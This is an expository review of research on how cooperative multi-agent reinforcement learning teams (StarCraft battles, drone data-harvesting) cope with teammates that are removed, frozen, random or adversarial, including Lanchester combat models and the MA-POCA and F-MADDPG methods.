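# Robustness of cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning to destroyed, malfunctioning and erratic teammates

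## Learned teams and the ways a teammate can fail

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is a branch of machine learning in which several software agents learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. In cooperative MARL, all the agents receive the same reward, a number that measures how well the team is doing, and training adjusts each agent's behaviour to increase the total reward. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) gives autonomous drones, self-driving cars and energy distribution as examples of multi-agent problems.

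Most of the training takes place in simulation. *Coach-Assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unexpected Crashed Agents* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) points out that the simulators assume every agent always works normally. Real drones suffer motor faults, software crashes and enemy fire. Researchers studying robustness to failed teammates measure how much performance a trained team loses when a member disappears, stalls, behaves erratically or works against the team, and they look for training methods that reduce the loss.

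### How a cooperative team learns

The standard formal model of such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, builds it from these parts:

- I, the set of n agents;
- S, the set of states, where a state is the full description of the situation at one moment;
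- Aᵢ, the actions open to agent i (one choice from every agent makes up the joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ));
- P(s′ | s, a), the probability that the world moves from state s to state s′ when the agents take joint action a;
- R(s, a), the reward, a single number for the whole team;
- Oᵢ, the observations that agent i can receive, and O, the probability of each observation given the joint action and the new state;
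- T, the number of time steps in an episode (one run of the task), and γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

At each step all agents choose at once. Agent i chooses by its policy πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ), which gives the probability of action aᵢ after hᵢ, the agent's own record of past observations and actions. The joint policy is the product of the individual ones,

π(a | h) = π₁(a₁ | h₁) × … × πₙ(aₙ | hₙ),

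and training searches for the joint policy with the highest expected total reward, J(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)].

The reward depends on the joint action, so a bad action by one broken machine can spoil the result for the whole team. Because the joint policy is a product of the agents' individual policies, a failure that replaces one of them leaves the others unchanged. The remaining agents keep choosing actions that suited the teammate they trained with, unless their own observations lead them to act differently.

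Only tiny Dec-POMDPs can be solved exactly because, as Amato notes, the worst-case computation is essentially doubly exponential. Practical algorithms therefore approximate, most of them through centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, which runs in a simulator, the learning algorithm may use the observations and actions of all agents and even the true state. After training, each agent acts only on its own history, so the agents need no radio link during the mission. However, the only component with information about the whole team, which is therefore best placed to detect that a member has stopped working, is no longer present when the mission starts.

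Most work on failing teammates builds on four algorithms of this kind. Two of them learn Q-values, estimates of the total future reward that follows from taking a given action a after a given history h. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017) introduced VDN, which approximates the team's Q-value as the sum of one Q-value per agent, Q_tot = Q₁(h₁, a₁) + … + Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ). Training fits the sum to the team reward, and afterwards each agent takes the action with the highest value in its own Qᵢ.

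QMIX replaces the sum with a small neural network, the mixing network, whose weights cannot be negative. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020) impose this restriction in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* so that a rise in one agent's value never lowers the team's. Each agent can therefore maximise its own value independently, and the resulting joint action also maximises the network's estimate of the team's value. After training, the agents act without the mixing network. According to Amato, QMIX should fail where the right action for one agent depends on what another does at the same step.

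MADDPG and MAPPO instead train explicit policies using a critic, a second network that scores how well the team is doing. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017) introduced MADDPG in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*. Its critic takes in the observations and actions of all agents, while each policy takes in only its own agent's observation and outputs a continuous action such as a direction and force. Amato says MADDPG is no longer widely used because newer methods often perform better, but it still appears in robustness studies. MAPPO adapts proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular single-agent method, to teams. It limits how far one update can shift a policy and gives the critic global information during training. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) found that this fairly simple method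 matched or beat more elaborate ones in most of their tests.

### The test worlds

Researchers usually test these algorithms on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of 14 small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. Each allied unit is a separate agent, and the game's built-in script controls the enemy. Maps are named after the armies. On 3s5z, which Zhao and colleagues call 3s5z_vs_3s5z, three Stalkers (which shoot from a distance) and five Zealots (which fight at close quarters) face an identical force. On 5m_vs_6m, five Marines face six.

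The usual score is the win rate, the share of test battles in which the team kills every enemy unit before time runs out. Samvelyan and colleagues run 32 test battles at each evaluation, so one battle changes the win rate by about three percentage points. Small differences between methods therefore mean little unless researchers repeat the whole training several times.

In SMAC, an agent observes a teammate only if the teammate is alive and within sight range, so, as Samvelyan and colleagues note, it cannot distinguish a dead teammate from a distant one. Units also die in ordinary battles, so a team trained on SMAC has often lost members, although always to the enemy and usually after the lost unit has done some fighting. The team has also experienced a little randomness, because in their standard set-up each agent explores by taking a random action 5% of the time even late in training. It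 has not experienced a living teammate that does nothing useful for a whole battle.

A more basic weakness of SMAC as a test of reactions is that a team can win some of its battles by replaying a memorised sequence of actions. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained policies that received only the time step and the agent's identity number. On 3s5z and several other maps, such a policy, trained with MAPPO, did as well as one with full observations, and the approach failed completely on only four maps. Because these policies receive no information about allies or enemies, they cannot respond to the loss of a teammate.

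SMACv2 prevents memorisation by drawing unit types and starting positions afresh for every battle. It also gives units their true sight and attack ranges, except that units that fight hand to hand have a minimum attack range. Symmetric battles have 5, 10 or 20 units a side, and in harder battles 10 units face 11 or 20 face 23. Yu and colleagues report a median win rate of 96.9% for MAPPO on the original SMAC map 3s5z, while Ellis and colleagues report roughly even win rates on SMACv2's symmetric maps and very low ones for 20 against 23. A drop of ten points after a failure therefore means something different on each benchmark, and should be reported with the nominal performance (the score with no failure).

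SMACv2 has an optional, harsher setting that hides each enemy from every agent except the first to spot it. In this setting, a team that loses one unit can also lose all sight of an enemy.

Smaller environments make the effect of a failure easier to trace. In Level-Based Foraging, agents move around a grid and collect food. Each agent and each food item has a level, and agents can collect an item only if their combined levels at least equal the item's, so losing one strong agent can leave the team permanently unable to collect some food. In Traffic Junction, cars that can see only a very short distance follow fixed routes through a crossing and choose at each step whether to drive or brake, usually while exchanging messages. The particle environments of Lowe and colleagues represent agents as discs on a plane. In cooperative navigation, the discs must cover a set of landmarks without colliding,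 and in predator-prey, several slow agents chase a faster one.

### Four failures

Let k be the agent that fails and t_f the step at which it fails. Before t_f, the set of active agents is I and every aᵢ comes from πᵢ. From t_f onwards, the failures change this as follows.

| Failure | Active agents | Action of agent k |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | I without k | none; aₖ drops out of the joint action |
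| Freeze | I | aₖ = "do nothing" at every step |
| Random fault | I | aₖ drawn by chance from Aₖ, usually with equal odds |
| Adversarial teammate | I | aₖ drawn from a substitute policy π̂ₖ, chosen to make J as low as possible |

Removal and freeze are easy to confuse in code, because simulators tend to keep a fixed number of slots in the joint action and fill a missing agent's slot with "do nothing", as SMAC does for dead units. Unlike a removed drone, a frozen one still takes up space, appears in its teammates' observations and may draw enemy fire. In Traffic Junction, a frozen car blocks the road.

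An adversarial test bounds the damage from a freeze or a random fault, so it is useful even where nobody expects sabotage. With the other agents' policies fixed, π̂ₖ is the policy that minimises J(π̂ₖ, π₋ₖ), where π₋ₖ denotes the policies of every agent except k. Doing nothing and acting at random are also policies available to agent k, so the true minimum cannot be higher than the score under either fault, provided the fault begins at the same moment as the attack. The bound does not cover removal, which also changes the set of agents. In practice, a search algorithm finds only an approximate minimum, so the damage it reports may be less than the worst possible.

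*Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) uses three substitutes for an agent's trained policy: a random policy, a greedy worst-case policy and an adversarial policy trained by reinforcement learning. The perturbed agent follows the mixture επ̂ + (1 − ε)π, where π̂ is the substitute and π is the trained policy, with ε = 0.2 when one agent is at fault and ε = 0.1 when all of them are. At ε = 0.2, the trained policy keeps four-fifths of the weight, so the fault is much milder than full hostile control (ε = 1). An "action attack on one agent" can therefore refer to faults of very different size in different papers.

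Lost communication and false sensor readings are a different kind of failure, because the agent still follows its own policy and only its input is wrong. Its action aᵢ comes from πᵢ(· | h̃ᵢ), where h̃ᵢ is a history with missing messages or corrupted readings. Li and colleagues accordingly distinguish disturbances of observations, disturbances of actions, and changes in the environment, such as a different mass or velocity.

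Sensor faults and action faults can be hard for teammates to tell apart, since a drone with a dead camera may fly as if its actions were random. The two still need different remedies. Training can teach an agent to cope with its own noisy sensors, but once agent k's policy has lost control of its actions, training agent k does not help and only the remaining agents can adapt.

### Where studies differ

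Timing is one reason that two experiments on the same kind of failure can test quite different things. Zhao and colleagues have an agent crash at the start of an episode and stay crashed to the end. If an agent instead fails halfway through, its teammates have already taken up positions that assume it will do its part, but it has also done some of its work.

A fault may also be temporary, in which case there are two quantities to measure. Li and colleagues call them robustness (performance during the disturbance) and resilience (recovery after it ends).

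The number of failures is hard to interpret without the size of the team. One of the three Stalkers on the map 3s_vs_5z is a third of the force, whereas one of the 27 Marines on 27m_vs_30m is less than 4%.

Most models also assume that agents fail independently of one another, which can greatly understate the risk of losing the whole team. If each of eight agents has a 10% chance of failing during a mission, an average of 0.8 agents fail per mission. With independent failures, no agent fails in 43% of missions, and all eight fail in about one mission in a hundred million. If instead a single cause, such as a faulty software update, has a 10% chance of disabling the entire team, all eight fail in one mission out of ten, even though the average number of failures is the same.

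Finally, the survivors may or may not be able to observe the failure. In Zhao and colleagues' first example, a grid world, an agent observes only its own location, so no policy could react to the partner's breakdown. The best the agent can do is behave in a way that works tolerably whether or not its partner has broken down.

### From one time step to a whole mission

Some studies give a crash rate, the probability that an agent is out of order for a whole episode. Others give a per-step failure probability p. To compare them, suppose that p is the same at every step and that the steps are independent. The agent gets through one step with probability 1 − p and through T steps with probability (1 − p)^T, so it fails at some point during the mission with probability

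1 − (1 − p)^T.

For p = 0.002 and T = 100 this gives 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18, so a fault with a 0.2% chance of occurring at each step stops the agent in about 18% of missions. The approximation p × T gives 20%, which is close enough here, but it is useless for long missions, where it exceeds 100%. For a team of n agents that fail independently, the exponent becomes nT, so eight agents have about an 80% chance of at least one failure in the same 100 steps.

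Mission length matters as much as p. In Li and colleagues' experiments, an episode lasts about 80 steps in robot-hand manipulation and about 1,600 in quadrotor navigation. At p = 0.002, an agent would fail in 15% of the manipulation episodes and 96% of the navigation episodes. The simulator's designer also chooses how much time a step represents, so a per-step failure probability is meaningful for a real machine only if the length of a step in seconds is known.

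Conversely, a crash rate of 10% over 100 steps corresponds to p = 1 − 0.9^(1/100), or roughly 0.001. But failures that are equally likely per mission can still lead to different losses of working time. With an 18% crash rate, a crashed agent contributes nothing from the first step, so the team loses an average of 18% of each agent's working time. With p = 0.002 and permanent failures, breakdowns can happen at any of the 100 steps, so the average loss is between 9 and 10%.

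## Why the surviving agents perform worse

A team's score can fall after an agent fails for two reasons. Fewer working agents remain to shoot, search or carry, and the survivors may coordinate badly because they keep to behaviour that made sense only with a working partner. Better training can restore coordination but cannot replace the lost agent. Win rate reflects both effects, so a large drop does not by itself show that the team learned badly.

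### Two agents and two buttons

Zhao and colleagues built a small example in which almost all of the performance loss comes from failed coordination. Two agents move around a 10 × 10 grid with two buttons. The team receives −1 for each step, or 5 for a step on which an agent touches a button, and the episode ends after 20 steps or once the agents have touched both. The starting positions are fixed. The researchers trained the pair with QMIX for 2 million steps, then froze one agent for a whole test episode.

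When both agents work, each walks to the button nearer to it and the episode ends. When one is frozen, the other takes the shortest path to its own button and then wanders until time runs out, so the team scores 5 − 19 = −14. If the working agent instead reached its own button in 4 steps and the other button in 8 more, it would finish at step 12 with a score of 10 − 10 = 0. One agent has enough time to reach both buttons, so the team's reduced capacity does not explain the failure.

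Zhao and colleagues blame partial observation, since neither agent can observe the other. That cannot be the whole explanation, because agents they trained with simulated crashes had the same observations and pressed both buttons. The survivor does not need to detect the failure, because if the episode is still running after it has pressed its own button, the other button still needs pressing, whether the partner is frozen or slow. Walking to the second button is therefore always right, and does no harm when the partner works.

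QMIX probably didn't learn this rule because ordinary training almost never rewards it. Once both agents head reliably for their own buttons, the episode ends soon after the first press. The training data then contain few steps where one agent has pressed its button and its partner has not, so the Q-values for those steps stay poorly fitted, and an agent that follows them may well wander.

### A disrupted Marine and eight Stalkers

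The same researchers looked at individual StarCraft battles in which the failed unit acts at random. In one, Marines fight Zealots. The Marines shoot from a distance but have half the Zealots' health and are no faster, so they do best by taking turns to fire and draw the enemy towards them. When one Marine starts acting at random, a healthy Marine nearby also stops acting sensibly, so the team loses more than one unit's contribution. Marines trained with crashes were not disrupted in this way, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the Marines' familiarity with abnormal observations.

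In the other battle, on the map 8s_vs_3s5z, eight Stalkers face three Stalkers and five Zealots. Eight working Stalkers can win by attacking without pause, which is the only tactic they learned under QMIX. With some of them out of action, this tactic loses. The crash-trained team used a better one, in which some Stalkers draw off the slower Zealots by kiting (shooting, stepping back and shooting again) while the others concentrate their fire on the enemy Stalkers. Zhao and colleagues conclude that once a simple tactic wins, agents have little incentive to learn another.

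Both accounts are based on illustrated battles, with no count of how often either pattern occurs. They suggest how coordination breaks down but do not measure how much of the lower win rate is due to that breakdown.

### Testing the explanations

These examples suggest that the surviving agents perform worse because their policies were fitted to teammates that always work, they receive observations that never came up in training, and they had no incentive to learn a second way to win. Researchers also blame neural networks with fixed-size inputs.

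*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes* (Lamenza, Olivieri de Souza and Endler, 2026) reports an experiment that bears on the first two. Simulated drones collect data from ground sensors by flying within 20 metres of them, and the mission succeeds if they reach every sensor within 500 seconds. Lamenza and colleagues trained one policy on teams of exactly five drones and another on teams of varying size. No drones failed during training. They then tested both policies with five drones, each of which could fail permanently at any step, though the simulator always kept at least one working. As the failure probability rose, the success rate fell sharply for the policy trained only on five drones but stayed high for the other.

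The drones and the task were the same, so the difference must come from training. But training with varied team sizes removes two causes at once, because the policy no longer relies on exactly four partners and has already received observations with fewer than four. In this simulator a failed drone disappears from its teammates' observations immediately, so a team of five that loses two looks to the survivors like a team of three. At a per-step failure probability of 1, only one drone remains after the first step. Training on varied teams already includes this situation. For teams of one to eight drones, the researchers recommend sampling each team size n with probability proportional to 1/n. Under that rule, 37% of training episodes begin with a single drone. The experiment used one training run per condition, so chance differences between runs could affect the size of the gap.

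Unfamiliar observations can be a problem even when every agent works. *Data-Driven Distributed Common Operational Picture from Heterogeneous Platforms using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes combat tests in which the enemy started from positions not used in training. The win rate averaged 0.837 for the paper's own method and 0.645 for the next best, so how a team learns strongly affects how it copes with a new situation. In the paper's method, agents build a shared picture of the battlefield, which kept showing dead units as alive for a few time steps. Survivors that rely on such a picture can therefore act on false information just after a loss.

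A neural network is usually designed with a fixed number of input slots for each teammate. Shi, Pei and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Fault Tolerance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that when an agent fails, its slots suddenly hold invalid values, which can disrupt both the policies and the critic. The critic isn't used during a mission, so only the invalid values in the survivors' own observations matter then. Even when training includes faults, learning is uneven, because the stored examples from before a fault resemble one another while those from after it vary with which agent failed and when.

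Lamenza and colleagues' results suggest that fixed-size inputs alone are not enough to make surviving agents perform worse. Their comparison network had fixed slots and filled the empty ones with −1. It also reached a success rate of nearly 100% when trained on varied team sizes, and with a single drone its success rate was 6.5 percentage points higher than that of their flexible network, which ignores empty slots. It learned more slowly, needing 9.8 million training steps instead of 5.3 million to succeed reliably in 90% of tests, and its missions took 7.2 seconds longer on average. A fixed-size network can therefore handle missing teammates if its training includes empty slots.

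The evidence on incentives is weaker. The crash-trained Stalkers show that QMIX can learn the kiting tactic, but crashes in training change the observations as well as the difficulty. Zhao and colleagues suggest that harder training may produce better policies, but their experiments add difficulty only through crashes. A cleaner test would train a team without failures against a stronger enemy, then check whether it copes better with a failure.

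Some coordination depends on an agent's position, regardless of its policy. In an example from Shi and colleagues, three agents with short-range radios chase prey, and the middle one relays messages between the other two. If it fails, the outer agents lose contact. A pair trained to hunt on its own could learn to stay within radio range, but the two survivors of a trio may be too far apart when the failure happens.

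### How much strength one unit is worth

For lost strength, there is a simple model of combat that predates machine learning by decades. Frederick Lanchester published it in 1916, and Stanescu, Barriga and Buro (2015), in *Using Lanchester Attrition Laws for Combat Prediction in StarCraft*, adapted it to the game. Let A and B be the numbers of units on the two sides, and let α and β be the rates at which one unit of A and one unit of B destroy enemy units. If every unit can always fire at some enemy, then

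dA/dt = −βB and dB/dt = −αA.

Dividing one equation by the other gives αA dA = βB dB. Integrating this shows that αA² − βB² stays constant during the fight. A wins if this quantity is positive, and B wins if it is negative. Under this result, known as Lanchester's square law, a side's fighting strength grows with the square of its numbers but only linearly with the effectiveness of each unit.

With equal units, 8 against 8 is a draw. If one side loses an eighth of its units at the start, its strength falls by 23%, from 8² = 64 to 7² = 49, and the larger side wins with √(64 − 49) ≈ 3.9 units left. Each of the seven remaining units would have to be 64/49 ≈ 1.31 times as effective to make the fight even again. If kill rates are equal, even a perfectly coordinated team of seven should still lose.

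Real fights involve chance, but the equations are deterministic. *On a stochastic version of Lanchester's model of combat* (2019) discusses a random version called the OK Corral model. Units die one at a time, and each side's chance of suffering the next death is proportional to the number of enemies firing at it. Calculating the odds from this model gives seven units a 33% chance of beating eight, and six units an 18% chance. Losing one of eight units thus cuts the win rate from 50% to 33%, even though the survivors fight as well as before.

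Coordination affects α in the model because units are more effective when they concentrate their fire or take turns drawing the enemy, and less effective when they get in one another's way. If losing the eighth unit also made each survivor 10% less effective, the team's strength would fall from 49 to about 44. Zhao and colleagues' disrupted Marine is an example of this additional loss.

### Where the square law fails

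The square law assumes identical units that can all reach the enemy, fixed kill rates, no terrain and no reinforcements. Stanescu and colleagues found that an exponent of about 1.56 fitted best on average in simulated battles from the original StarCraft, a predecessor of the game used in SMAC. This is between the square law's exponent of 2 and the exponent of 1 in Lanchester's linear law, which applies when each unit can fight only one opponent at a time. With a smaller exponent, losing a unit weakens the team less.

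| Exponent | Enemy units left after 7 against 8 | Extra effectiveness the seven need for an even fight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (linear law) | 1.0 | 14% |
| 1.56 (simulated StarCraft) | 2.7 | 23% |
| 2 (square law) | 3.9 | 31% |

The seven lose under all three exponents. The square law also did well on recorded games between professional players. In *Combat Models for RTS Games*, Uriarte and Ontañón (2016) used a version adjusted for different unit types and correctly predicted the winner in 94.1% of 6,066 combats. However, lopsided fights are easy to predict, so a high average is weak evidence of accuracy in near-even ones. The researchers also kept only combats that ended with one army destroyed, whereas most of those they detected ended when reinforcements arrived. Their models predicted the survivors less accurately when both armies contained several unit types, as they do on 3s5z.

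In SMAC, a trained team can outfight an equal number of scripted enemies, as MAPPO does on 3s5z. If the team is more than 31% more effective than the script, the square law still favours it after it loses one of its eight units. The 5m_vs_6m scenario requires a larger advantage even before any unit fails, because the strengths are 25 and 36. Chance also affects the outcome, because the time a unit must wait between shots is partly random, as Rashid and colleagues note.

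Other combat research gives further reason not to rely on the exact figures. In tests with an agent-based combat simulation, *A Metamodel for Describing the Outcomes of the Mana Cellular Automaton* found that extra agents improved a side's loss ratio less than the square law predicts. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) argues that Lanchester's model poorly matches the recorded outcomes of individual historical battles because of random effects.

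The law fits many drone missions even less well. A drone that destroys itself on its target does not keep firing, and a jammer can disable a whole group at once. Some missions have no enemy to shoot at. In Lamenza and colleagues' task, flights took 24.6 seconds on average with eight drones and 23.6 with seven, so losing the eighth at the start would not have measurably slowed the team. A single drone took 118.8 seconds. Where agents divide up work that any of them can do, a loss may only delay the work, and the delay may be small if the team was larger than the job required.

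### Comparing with a team trained at the reduced size

How much strength a loss costs therefore depends on the task, and it is better to measure it than to assume a formula. The fair test compares the damaged team with one trained from the start at the reduced size. Suppose a team of n agents loses f of them at the start of an episode. Let J(n) be the score of the undamaged team, D the score of the damaged one, and J(n − f) the score of a team trained with n − f agents. Then

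J(n) − D = [J(n) − J(n − f)] + [J(n − f) − D].

The first bracket estimates the effect of lost strength, and the second estimates the effect of lost coordination. In an invented example, eight agents win 90% of battles, the seven survivors win 50%, and a team trained as seven wins 70%. Lost strength then accounts for 20 points (90 − 70) and lost coordination for the other 20 (70 − 50). If we compared the survivors only with the original eight, we would wrongly attribute all 40 points to their training.

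For a fair comparison with the survivors, the smaller reference team must have the same algorithm and enough training, because a badly trained reference team would make coordination losses look too small. If the failure happens halfway through a mission, the reference team must take over from the same positions and with the same damage. If the failed teammate is frozen or acting at random rather than gone, the reference team should train with such a teammate present. The reference team also has an information advantage because its size never changes, while survivors may be unable to observe that a partner has failed.

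*Post-Training Policy Replication for Strategy-Following Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning across Team Sizes* (2026) comes close to this design. Four agents first learn to collect objects. The researchers then copy one of the four policies, without further training, to teams of three, four and five, and compare them with teams that learned from scratch at each size. The copied policies earned 7.07% less reward with four agents and 3.60% less with five. Those gaps measure the effects of copying a policy and of adding an agent. Only the three-agent team resembles one that has lost a member, but it starts the episode with three agents, so none of them has to adjust midway.

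Results for enlarged teams do not carry over to reduced ones. In earlier work that Lamenza and colleagues summarise, policies trained on larger drone teams did poorly with fewer drones, while those moved to teams of equal or larger size remained effective. Their newer experiment comes closer to a fair comparison, although it does not train a separate team at each reduced size. The policy trained on varied teams kept succeeding with the same surviving drones, so those drones could still do the task, and most of the other policy's decline must come from what it had learned.

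Zhao and colleagues did not train a reduced team for StarCraft. To deal with lost strength, they designed two of their four maps, 8m_vs_5z and 8s_vs_3s5z, to give the learning team more strength than it needed. Any gain by their crash-trained teams over the ordinary ones under the same failures shows that at least that much of the loss was avoidable. Yet on three of the four maps, when the crash rate rose from 1% to 10%, the crash-trained teams lost nearly as many points as the ordinary ones, or more. Lost strength would produce that pattern, but so would crash training that taught the survivors too little. Only a team trained at the reduced size could separate the two explanations.

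## Agents destroyed or lost for good during a mission

Removal is the only one of the four failures that changes the number of agents, and most multi-agent algorithms are designed for a fixed number. When a drone is permanently lost, part of each surviving drone's input goes empty, and the critic has to estimate the value of a smaller team. If the lost drone's last actions help the team later, training should also credit those actions, even though the drone no longer exists.

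### What goes into an empty slot

The simplest remedy is padding. The programmer keeps a slot for every agent and fills a dead agent's slot with a constant. Cohen, Teng and colleagues (2021), in *On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, examine the formal version of this trick. An agent that dies enters an absorbing state and stays there until the episode ends. Whatever action the algorithm records for the dead agent k has no effect, so

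P(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, a₋ₖ),

where a₋ₖ is the joint action without agent k. On paper the team still has n agents, so existing algorithms run without changes.

The constant that stands in for a lost agent has to be a value that no living agent can produce. Cohen and colleagues show why with a toy problem, in which a small neural network learns to average up to ten numbers between 0.25 and 0.75, with a constant in place of any missing ones. When the constant was 0, the network learned the task but needed more examples when more slots could be empty. When the constant was 0.4, which could also be a real number, the network could never fully solve the task. The task was far easier when every example had the same number of empty slots, so much of the difficulty came from changes in that number. A network with attention, a mechanism that can process a list of any length, received only the real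 numbers and did better than the network that also received constants.

SMAC uses this kind of padding and returns all zeros for a dead unit. MAPPO uses a variant called death masking, which adds the unit's identity number to the zeros. Survivors cannot tell a dead teammate from a distant one, which is the kind of harmful overlap that the toy problem illustrates.

Units die in ordinary SMAC battles, so removing a teammate should disturb a policy trained there less than having a living teammate that stands still. Removal at the first step is less familiar, because ordinary battles rarely combine a missing teammate with an enemy at full strength. Still, a team may cope well with removal on SMAC just because it trained on SMAC, so any method meant to improve robustness to removal should be compared with plain QMIX or MAPPO under the same removals.

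Masking is the alternative to padding. The network receives a list of ones and zeros marking which slots are valid and leaves the others out of its calculations, so it does not have to learn what an empty slot means.

### Credit for a reward that comes after death

Cohen and colleagues also named the posthumous credit assignment problem. An agent may take an action that ends its own part in the episode but lets its teammates earn a reward later. If the agent's training record stops at its death, the record omits that reward, and training will discourage the useful action or at best fail to reinforce it.

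In their test task, Dungeon Escape, five agents are locked in a room with a dragon that holds a key. An agent that runs into the dragon kills it and dies too, and the dragon drops the key. The team earns 1 point if a surviving agent carries the key to the door. If the door opens 20 steps after the sacrifice and the discount factor is 0.99, the sacrifice is worth 0.99¹⁹ ≈ 0.83 to the team, but the return recorded for the dead agent is 0.

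MA-POCA, the algorithm that Cohen and colleagues propose, solves this with a critic that takes in only the living agents. It adapts an earlier method called COMA. The critic V estimates the team's future reward from the observations of however many agents are alive, using attention and then an average to turn them into a vector of fixed length. The training target for an action at step t combines estimates of the form

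G⁽ⁿ⁾ = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₜ₊ₙ + γⁿV(agents alive at t + n)

over different values of n. An agent that died at step t gets the same target as everybody else, so the later reward reaches it through the survivors' value.

A shared target does not show how much each agent contributed, so MA-POCA subtracts from it a separate baseline for each agent j. A second network computes this baseline by estimating the same return from the observations of all living agents and the actions of all of them except j. The difference measures how much better or worse agent j's action was than its usual behaviour.

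Cohen and colleagues trained each algorithm ten times on each of four tasks. MA-POCA learned much faster than COMA with zero-padding on the two tasks where agents die or appear during the episode, and slightly faster on the other two. COMA eventually reached the best policy, so the absorbing states slowed its training but did not worsen its final performance. With PPO, where each agent learned only from its own record, the agents escaped the dungeon about half the time, when one of them bumped into the dragon by accident. Their reward then fell during training, which suggests they were learning to avoid the dragon.

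These deaths result from the agents' own actions. The experiments show that a team can learn to make a worthwhile sacrifice, but they do not test whether the survivors cope when a teammate drops out at random.

### F-MADDPG

Lamenza and colleagues designed F-MADDPG, a variant of MADDPG, to handle random, permanent drone losses in their data-harvesting task. All drones use the same policy network, which takes the relative positions of the 12 nearest uncollected sensors and the 7 nearest working teammates, plus the drone's own identity number. It outputs a direction and a speed. The team earns 10 points for each newly collected sensor. On a step without a collection, it loses points equal to the fraction of sensors still uncollected, so half a point when half remain.

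The first part of the design is masked attention. The network converts each teammate's position into a vector, and every vector is then updated with information from the others. In the standard form of attention, the weight that entry i gives to entry j is

αᵢⱼ = bⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₗ bₗ exp(sᵢₗ),

where sᵢⱼ is a learned relevance score and bⱼ is 1 for a working teammate and 0 for an empty slot. An empty slot therefore gets zero weight. The network then averages the updated vectors of the valid entries, so its output has the same length for one teammate as for seven. It handles sensors in the same way. The critic does this with the observations and actions of the whole team, and labels each entry with the drone it came from.

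The second part is an activity mask in the learning target. Let mₜʲ be 1 if drone j is working at step t and 0 otherwise. The critic's training target for drone j is

yₜʲ = rₜ + γ(1 − dₜʲ) Q̄(survivors at t + 1),

where Q̄ is a slowly updated copy of the critic, and dₜʲ is 1 if the episode has ended or drone j has just failed. Suppose five drones are flying and drone 3 fails after acting at step t. Its target for that step is only the immediate reward rₜ. The other four drones get rₜ plus the discounted value of a four-drone team. From the next step on, m is 0 for drone 3, and because the training loss is an average over working drones only, its empty slot no longer influences the networks.

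This is the opposite of MA-POCA's choice, since a lost drone receives no credit for anything that happens later. Lamenza and colleagues found no sign that this caused trouble, probably because the drones fail at random, so no action can sacrifice a drone for a later reward, and each sensor gives its reward as soon as a drone reaches it. Averaged over many steps, cutting off the failed drone's target has roughly the same effect as multiplying γ by 1 − p, where p is the per-step failure probability. With p = 0.002, this changes γ very little.

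Ending the learning target at death would be riskier in combat, where a drone's actions affect whether it survives. If the remaining rewards are mostly penalties, this makes dying look attractive. If they are mostly gains, it makes the drone too cautious, because a useful sacrifice appears to forfeit them.

The third part is the choice of team sizes for training. Each working drone produces one training example per step, so larger teams produce more examples. If the simulator draws sizes from one to eight with equal odds and episodes last equally long, single drones supply 2.8% of the examples and teams of eight supply 22%. Drawing size n with probability proportional to 1/n corrects this imbalance, so that each size supplies 12.5%.

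The balance was only approximate. Late in training, teams of one and two supplied more than 12.5% of the examples and teams of five to eight supplied less, possibly because larger teams had learned to finish sooner. The rule still raised the success rate by an average of 3 percentage points over equal odds, and by 9.7 points for a drone working alone. Lamenza and colleagues also tried keeping equal odds but storing the examples in a separate bucket for each team size and drawing evenly from the buckets, which helped less than the rule did.

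### Results with random losses

Lamenza and colleagues trained each policy for 25 million steps on teams of 1 to 8 drones with 1 to 36 sensors, and tested it on 2,000 episodes per setting. In the main comparison, they trained three policies with different failure probabilities and tested each policy at the same three probabilities. The table gives the success rates.

| Per-step failure probability in training | Tested at 0 | Tested at 0.0005 | Tested at 0.002 |
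|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.60% | 99.60% | 99.66% |
| 0.0005 | 99.09% | 99.09% | 98.92% |
| 0.002 | 99.60% | 99.60% | 99.60% |

Failures during testing made almost no difference to any of the policies, and training with failures brought no consistent gain. The policy trained without failures took 31 seconds on average to finish a mission, compared with 36 to 37 seconds for the one trained at a failure rate of 0.0005 and 33 seconds for the one trained at 0.002. The policy trained at the middle rate was the slowest, which suggests that exposure to failures didn't matter much. With one training run per condition, chance could easily explain the order.

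Training without failures was probably enough because the simulator randomises the number of drones, the number of sensors and all their positions for each episode. After a loss, the remaining drones therefore face a smaller mission of a kind the policy was trained on. The policy also acts only on its current observation, so it has no memory of the lost drones that could mislead it.

That also explains the sharp decline of the policy trained only on teams of five, whose training included no missions with smaller teams. The same argument would not apply to SMAC, where every battle starts with a full, healthy team and never from the position that follows a loss.

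### How hard the test was

The failure probabilities in the table may cause few drones to fail during a mission. If one step lasts one second, a drone with p = 0.002 has about a 6% chance of failing during a 31-second mission. The five-drone comparison is the harder test because Lamenza and colleagues raised p as high as 1.

The simulator always spares the last working drone. This rule rarely matters for teams at low p, but it means that a drone flying alone could not fail. With one-second steps and p = 0.002, a lone drone would otherwise be lost in roughly a fifth of its 119-second missions. If the test episodes include equal numbers of each team size, dropping the rule would by itself lower the overall success rate by two or three points.

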